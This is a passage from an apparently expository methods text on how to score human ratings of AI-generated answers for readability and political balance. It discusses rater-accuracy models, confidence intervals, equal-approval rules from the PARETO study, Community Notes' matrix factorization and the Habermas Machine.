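Other methods give more weight to raters who seem more accurate. The best known is Dawid–Skene, a model from 1979 that assumes each text has one true label. A program first takes the majority's answer as each text's label. It then estimates how often each rater gives each answer when the label is, for example, "fair". Next, it recalculates the labels, giving more weight to the raters who seem accurate. It repeats the last two steps until the results barely change.

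MACE (Multi-Annotator Competence Estimation) is a simpler model. It assumes that a rater either reports the true label or ignores the text and answers out of habit, and it estimates how often each rater ignores the text. Both models work well for questions with right answers, such as whether a text mentions buses, and they can help find raters who click at random.

When raters judge balance, models that estimate each rater's accuracy, such as Dawid–Skene, can mistake a minority's view for incompetence. Suppose a study has more supporters of a congestion charge than opponents, and everyone labels texts about it "fair" or "unfair". The supporters' view usually becomes the "true" label, so the model might estimate that supporters are 90% accurate and opponents only 60%. Three supporters then call a new text fair, and three opponents call it unfair. If both labels were equally likely beforehand,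 the odds in favour of "fair" are (0.9 ÷ 0.1)³ to (0.6 ÷ 0.4)³, or about 216 to 1. The model therefore gives the text a more than 99% probability of being fair, even though the raters split evenly.

The opponents may have been right about what the text left out. The calculation also treats the three supporters' answers as independent evidence, although all three may have overlooked the same thing. MACE has the same weakness, because it can account for a consistent minority only by treating them as people who are not reading the text.

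The example study has too little data for Dawid–Skene, even on readability. With five possible answers, the model estimates 20 numbers for each rater, and each rater gives only six readability ratings. MACE estimates five numbers per rater, which is still too many for six ratings, while the ordinal mixed model estimates only one.

### Intervals

A system's score should come with an interval that shows how much it might change with other raters and other questions. Treating every rating as independent can make that interval far too narrow. Suppose 1,000 people each rate A's answer about the congestion charge, and another 1,000 rate B's. If the ratings have a standard deviation of one point, the 95% interval for the gap would be only about ±0.09. That interval is correct for those two answers but far too narrow for the overall gap between the systems. With the variation between questions assumed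 earlier for the example study, the gap on a single question could easily differ from the overall gap by 0.88 points.

The simplest remedy is to subtract A's average from B's on each of the 24 questions and treat the 24 differences as the data. Under the earlier assumptions, the average of these differences has a standard error of 0.149 points. If B leads by 0.40 points, the 95% interval is 0.40 ± 2.07 × 0.149, or from 0.09 to 0.71. The multiplier is 2.07 instead of the usual 1.96 because 24 differences give only a rough estimate of their spread.

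This method accounts for repeated questions but not fully for repeated raters, although that matters little with 72 raters. A mixed model can account for both, but only if it lets the gaps between systems vary from rater to rater and from question to question, as Howcroft and Rieser's does. The formula above doesn't allow this because it has only one term per rater and one per question. In the example study, a linear model with the same limitation would give a standard error of about 0.124 instead of 0.149, so its intervals would be about a sixth too narrow.

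The researchers should report intervals for the gaps between systems as well as for each system's score. The separate intervals for A and B can overlap even when B is clearly better, because both include the effect of questions that are hard for every system. Comparing three systems with each other also takes three tests, which raises the risk of finding a difference by chance. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky use the Holm–Bonferroni correction, which for three comparisons requires the smallest p-value to be below 0.05 ÷ 3, the next below 0.05 ÷ 2 and the largest below 0.05.

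### One number for readability and balance

Developers comparing many systems may want to add readability and balance together. Suppose they get these (invented) scores:

| | Readability | Balance | Simple average | Balance weighted at 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 3.8 | 3.5 | 3.65 | 3.62 |
| System B | 4.5 | 2.9 | 3.70 | 3.54 |

System B has the higher simple average even though raters found its answers less than fair. A modest change in the weights would put A ahead, and the ratings cannot establish which weights are right. Developers who tuned a system on the simple average could also raise its score by making one-sided answers easier to read.

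Even when readability and balance are weighted equally, the one that varies more across systems has more influence on the combined ranking. If systems range from 3.0 to 4.8 on readability but only from 3.2 to 3.4 on balance, the combined ranking will be almost the same as the readability ranking. Readability would have even more influence if raters gave readable text higher balance ratings (a halo effect).

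Ethayarajh and Jurafsky object to averaging ratings of several qualities because that treats the qualities as equally important. They suggest asking raters directly which system they prefer overall. That works for many purposes, but here an overall preference could hide unfairness, just as approval can.

The developers should keep the readability and balance scores separate. If they have to pick one system, they can set a minimum balance score before seeing the results and choose the most readable system that meets it. With a minimum of 3.2, they would choose A.

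## Scoring balance when the two sides disagree

An average over all raters rewards whatever the larger side likes. In the PARETO dataset from Stray and colleagues, answers written from a liberal perspective had an average approval of 0.75 from the liberal side of an issue and 0.47 from the conservative side, on a scale from 0 to 1. Answers written to be balanced had 0.69 and 0.68. In a pool that is 80% liberal, the one-sided answers win narrowly:

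one-sided: 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.47 = 0.694

balanced: 0.8 × 0.69 + 0.2 × 0.68 = 0.688

If each side supplies half the raters, the average score falls to 0.61 for the one-sided answers and barely changes for the balanced ones, at 0.685. The one-sided answers score higher only when liberals make up more than about 78% of the raters.

A milder imbalance among raters can still change which system comes first. GPT's ordinary answers scored 0.72 with liberals and 0.60 with conservatives, while Claude's scored 0.70 and 0.64. Claude leads when there are equal numbers of liberals and conservatives, but GPT leads once more than two-thirds of the raters are liberal. Quotas for political affiliation do not fully prevent this, because a pool split evenly between liberals and conservatives may still be 70% in favour of a congestion charge.

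### Four ways to count both sides

The table applies several scoring rules to four kinds of answer from PARETO, using averages over all 20 issues.

| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side | Pool 80% liberal | Sides weighted equally | Gap | Lower side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal perspective | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0.694 | 0.610 | 0.28 | 0.47 |
| Balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.688 | 0.685 | 0.01 | 0.68 |
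| GPT, ordinary | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.696 | 0.660 | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Grok, ordinary | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.608 | 0.605 | 0.01 | 0.60 |

Weighting the sides equally means averaging each side's ratings separately and then taking the midpoint. This removes the effect of having more raters from one side, but makes the score less precise. If 80 raters come from one side and 20 from the other, the midpoint is only as precise as one from 64 raters split evenly. Recruiting equal numbers is therefore better than correcting the imbalance afterwards. Equal weighting also puts the liberal-perspective answers slightly ahead of Grok's, although conservatives like them far less.

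The gap between the two sides' ratings has the opposite weakness, because it doesn't measure how much either side likes an answer. An answer that everybody hated would have a gap of zero. Grok's ordinary answers have the same gap as the balanced ones, but both sides like them less.

Taking the lower of the two sides' scores deals with both problems. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) uses this rule on votes from Pol.is, a website where people vote on each other's statements, so that a statement scores well only if both groups support it. But the rule ignores the higher score, so GPT and Grok tie at 0.60 even though liberals clearly prefer GPT's answers and conservatives like the two equally.

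Stray and colleagues use a two-step rule called maximum equal approval. They first discard any answer if another scores higher with one side and at least as high with the other. The remaining answers form the Pareto frontier. From these, they choose the answer with the smallest gap, |*s*₁ − *s*₂|, where *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the two sides' approval scores. In the table, Grok's answers are discarded because both sides prefer the balanced ones. GPT's remain because the only answers that liberals like more score lower with conservatives. The rule selects the balanced answers because they have the smallest gap of those left.

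In theory, the choice between the gap, the ratio of the two scores and the lower score makes little difference in the second step. Along the frontier, one side's approval rises only as the other's falls, so the two can be equal at no more than one point. If an answer exists at that point, all three versions select it. In PARETO's data, the three versions selected different answers on only about one issue in 20.

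Maximum equal approval is a good way to pick the best of several answers but an awkward way to score a system. A system can drop off the frontier because a competitor improved, even if its own answers and ratings stayed the same. Developers who want to track one system over time would do better to use each side's average rating and the lower of the two.

### What the PARETO study found

Each of the 7,434 participants rated four answers on seven statements, for a total of 208,152 ratings. The main results use only the statement "I approve of this AI response". For every issue, at least one kind of answer scored above 0.60 with both sides. Of the 20 issues, the balanced answers were on the frontier for 17 and won on 12 (60%). GPT's and Gemini's ordinary answers came next, with three wins each.

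The results are encouraging, but the approval was mild. A score of 0.50 means "neither agree nor disagree" and 0.75 means "agree", so even the balanced answers averaged a little below "agree". The winner on any single issue is uncertain, though the pattern across all 20 issues is more reliable. Each kind of answer got roughly 93 approval ratings per side on each issue. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 0.3, the gap between two kinds of answer has a standard error of about 0.04, which is larger than many of the differences that decide a winner.

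The balanced answers show what a format can achieve, but no system produced them unprompted. GPT-5.4 first argued each side's case separately, then condensed the two cases into paragraphs of equal length. Each side came first in half of the answers. The ordinary answers came from five models that had reasoning switched off and were asked for 150 words, so they may differ from what users normally see. All five models have since been superseded.

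| Ordinary answers from | Conservative side | Liberal side | Lower side, issue by issue | Typical gap on an issue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.08 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.09 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.12 |
| Grok 4.1 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.09 |
| Llama Maverick | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.13 |
| *Balanced answers, for comparison* | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.03 |

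The last column follows from the other three, because the lower of two scores is always their midpoint minus half the gap. It makes Grok look less balanced than its overall average does. On individual issues, Grok was about as lopsided as Claude and Gemini, but its leans cancelled out, so it seems almost perfectly even when averaged over all issues. It pleased liberals more on abortion and universal basic income, and conservatives more on deportation and transgender athletes. The gap has to be calculated for each issue before averaging, or these leans will be missed.

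Conservatives and liberals both rated balanced answers an average of 0.06 points lower in approval than answers that argued their own side, but the drop was much larger on some issues. Approval fell by 26% among conservatives on abortion and by 14% among liberals on moving police funding to social services. Both sides always got a paragraph of the same length, so Stray and colleagues attribute these drops to people disliking any inclusion of the other side. That may be right, but paragraphs of equal length can differ in quality, and conservatives may have thought that the one against abortion made their case badly.

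Approval fell on charged questions, most of all for the ordinary answers. One charged question asked why people want "free healthcare" when it means higher taxes and doctor's visits that feel like a trip to the DMV, the American vehicle-licensing office. Such questions may be harder to answer fairly. Raters may also have been reacting to the question itself, which many of them would have found irritating.

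### Working out the sides from the ratings

All these rules require researchers to know each rater's side. Community Notes, the fact-checking programme on the social network X, infers it from the ratings. Volunteers write notes that correct misleading posts, and other volunteers rate each note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe the scoring method, which they developed when X was still called Twitter. It uses matrix factorization, a technique from recommender systems that explains a large table of ratings with a few numbers for each rater and each item:

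predicted rating = *μ* + *i*<sub>u</sub> + *i*<sub>n</sub> + *f*<sub>u</sub> × *f*<sub>n</sub>

- *μ* is the general tendency to call notes helpful.
- *i*<sub>u</sub> is the rater's leniency.
- *f*<sub>u</sub> and *f*<sub>n</sub> are the viewpoints of the rater and the note, as positions on a line with zero in the middle. Their product is positive if both are on the same side and negative if they are on opposite sides.
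- *i*<sub>n</sub> is the helpfulness that leniency and shared viewpoint do not explain. This is the note's score.

A program adjusts all these numbers until the predicted ratings are as close as possible to the real ones. Raters who judge notes alike end up near each other on the line, although nobody asked them about their politics. The program also penalizes large numbers, and the penalty on *μ*, *i*<sub>u</sub> and *i*<sub>n</sub> is five times the penalty on viewpoints. It therefore attributes a rating to shared viewpoint where it can, and a note scores well only if raters with different viewpoints find it helpful.

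Suppose 90 supporters of the congestion charge and 10 opponents rate two answers in this way. The supporters are at +1 on the line and the opponents at −1, everyone is equally lenient, and *μ* is 0.5. Ignoring the penalties, the results are:

| | Supporters' average | Opponents' average | Plain average | Viewpoint *f*<sub>n</sub> | Score *i*<sub>n</sub> |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided answer | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.90 | +0.5 | 0 |
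| Even-handed answer | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0 | +0.3 |

For the one-sided answer, the formula predicts 0.5 + 0 + 0.5 = 1 for supporters and 0.5 + 0 − 0.5 = 0 for opponents, which matches their ratings. Viewpoint accounts for all of the ratings' deviation from *μ*, so the answer's score is zero despite its higher plain average. In this case, the score is the midpoint of the two sides' averages minus *μ*, so the method weights them equally.

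Community Notes publishes a note if its score reaches 0.40, so the even-handed answer would stay hidden too. Wojcik and colleagues compared the method with an earlier rule that required 84% of ratings to be "helpful". In a survey of Twitter users, Democrats found the notes it selected about 3 percentage points more helpful than those selected by simpler methods, and Republicans found them about 10 points more helpful. One would expect a larger gain among Republicans if the volunteers leaned left and the simpler methods had let them dominate. The team had also used the survey to help choose the method, so the gains may be somewhat overstated.

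People now use the same system to judge AI-written text. X lets AI programs propose notes, but human ratings still decide which ones appear, according to *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026). In a field test reported in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026), 13% of a language model's notes and 18% of human notes earned the "helpful" label. But only 1% of the model's notes were labelled "not helpful", compared with 4% of human notes, and the average scores were almost the same. The model's notes arrived later and received fewer ratings, which the scoring method penalises. A rating study can avoid that problem by collecting the same number of ratings for every text.

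Placing everyone on one line is a strong assumption. Wojcik and colleagues tried adding a second line, but it helped little on their small dataset. In *Two Fault Lines*, Andreou and Sirivianos (2026) repeated the calculation on 212.9 million ratings and found that a second line clearly improved predictions, while a third barely helped. The first line resembles left and right, and they interpret the second as trust in institutions. Among heavily rated notes that hardly divided people politically, X published 71.5% of those that also caused little disagreement on the second line, but 11.7% of those that caused the most. It is unclear whether X should have published more of these last notes, because their scores stayed low even with two lines.

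Matrix factorization suits a platform with millions of ratings and no survey of its users' opinions, but for the example study, asking raters for their positions is simpler and more accurate. Wojcik and colleagues excluded raters with fewer than ten ratings, and raters in the example study have six each. The method also gives each person a single position across all topics, whereas someone in the study may support the congestion charge and oppose rent control. Community Notes originally dropped raters whose ratings matched the provisional verdicts less than 66% of the time. In a balance study, that rule could remove people for holding an unusual view.

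### The Habermas Machine

Google DeepMind faced a related scoring problem with the Habermas Machine, a system that writes statements a divided group can accept. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues tested it in Britain, mostly with groups of about five people (*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, 2024). Each person wrote an opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafted many possible group statements, and a second predicted how each member would rank them. The system then used those predictions to simulate an election. Members rated how strongly they endorsed the resulting statements, criticised the winner and rated revised versions.

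Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of trained human mediators 56% of the time. The rating question asked whether people personally agreed with a statement, which is different from whether it was balanced, since a group may agree with a statement because it avoids the dispute. When 155 outsiders compared the two kinds of statement, they found the machine's clearer and more informative, but their judgements showed no significant difference in whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority view.

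The project's scoring rules are more useful here than its results. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) explain in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* that a 2022 predecessor tried several rules, from averaging everyone's predicted approval to counting only the unhappiest member's, which is the lower-side rule applied to individuals. The later version used rankings because approval scores are comparable only if one person's "strongly agree" means the same as another's. People can also influence the result by exaggerating their scores. If opponents of the congestion charge knew that the lower side's score would decide the result, they could give any answer a low score by marking it "very unfairly". Researchers should therefore not tell raters how they will combine the ratings.

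### Objections to equal approval

Critics of equal approval worry that it gives weak positions too much influence. If 95% of people hold one view and 5% the other, the small group controls half the score, and developers could raise that score by treating a fringe belief as a serious option. Jonathan Stray, writing for the Center for Human-Compatible AI, would not want every answer about the earth's shape to hedge, but he would include the case for a flat earth if the user believed it or if a policy debate came to depend on it. He would consider both how many people hold a position and how many it affects. The example study's 30% rule covers only the number who hold it.

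Equal approval can also seem naive when one side has much more power. It gives a minority as much weight as a majority, but this doesn't help the weaker side when that side is the larger one, as workers are in a dispute with their employers. Stray and colleagues also argue that a system which openly favoured one side would lose the other side's trust, and people would retreat to separate sources of information. They accept that unequal weights may sometimes be right. Publishing both sides' averages lets readers who want different weights apply their own.

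A score based only on the gap between the two sides' ratings can reward refusals. Suppose a system declines to discuss the congestion charge and gets 0.30 from both sides. Its gap is zero, which is perfect, but its lower-side score is poor, and under maximum equal approval it would lose to any answer that both sides rated higher. Bland answers are harder to deal with. "There are good arguments on both sides" might earn a respectable 0.60 from everyone while telling them nothing. The comprehension questions in the example study would reveal this, because readers could not state either side's case afterwards.

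Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) make a more basic objection in *Position*, arguing that true political neutrality is neither feasible nor always desirable, and that developers can only approximate it. Equal approval is compatible with that view because it measures how two particular groups react to an answer, not whether the answer is neutral in any deeper sense.

Many issues have more than two sides. Some people would support a congestion charge only if low-paid workers were exempt, and neither "for" nor "against" describes them well. Researchers can easily extend the lower-side rule by taking the lowest score among three or more groups, but choosing the groups is harder. Stray and colleagues suggest a method that picks a fixed number of positions to represent people in proportion. With three positions and 300 people, any sufficiently like-minded group of 100 would be represented. Smaller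 groups could still go unrepresented, and *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (2026) raises the same concern about methods that reward agreement across groups, because niche views may be minority voices or new ideas. Cost also limits the number of groups, since a third group of three raters per text would raise the example study from 432 to 648 ratings per rating question.

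Issues that cut across left and right cause less trouble, because researchers can define the sides separately for each question. Combining the questions is harder. PARETO's averages for "the conservative side" require labelling one position on every issue as more conservative, even on issues such as labour unions that barely follow the main political divide. Some of those labels would be arbitrary for the example study's 24 questions.

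### A balance score for the example study

In the example study, the researchers can avoid these labels by using only the size of each gap, not its direction. Every text has three raters from each side, so a system's plain average already weights the sides equally. The researchers then need to measure how far apart the sides were on a typical question.

Scoring each text by the lower of the two sides' average ratings would not work well with only three raters per side. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of one point, chance makes the lower average about 0.33 points too low when the sides really agree, but has almost no effect when they are really two points apart. The rule would therefore penalise the fairest texts most.

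A better method is to square the gap on each question, average the squares over the 24 questions, and subtract the amount that chance would produce. With three raters per side, that amount is 1/3 + 1/3, or about 0.67. The square root of what remains is the typical gap. For systems A and B, whose invented balance scores were 3.5 and 2.9, the results might be:

| | Average balance rating | Average squared gap | After subtracting 0.67 | Typical gap |
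|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 3.5 | 0.90 | 0.23 | 0.5 points |
| System B | 2.9 | 2.20 | 1.53 | 1.2 points |

If the two sides agreed about every answer, the average squared gap would exceed 1.0 only about 5% of the time. A's gap could therefore be due to chance, but B's almost certainly is not. B's answers are less fair on average and more divisive.

A gap on a single answer is much weaker evidence. Supporters and opponents differed by 1.7 points on the congestion answer, but chance alone would produce a gap at least that large on about three of the 72 texts. The researchers should read the answer, see what it leaves out, and have more people from both sides rate it before they tell its developers that it treats opponents unfairly.
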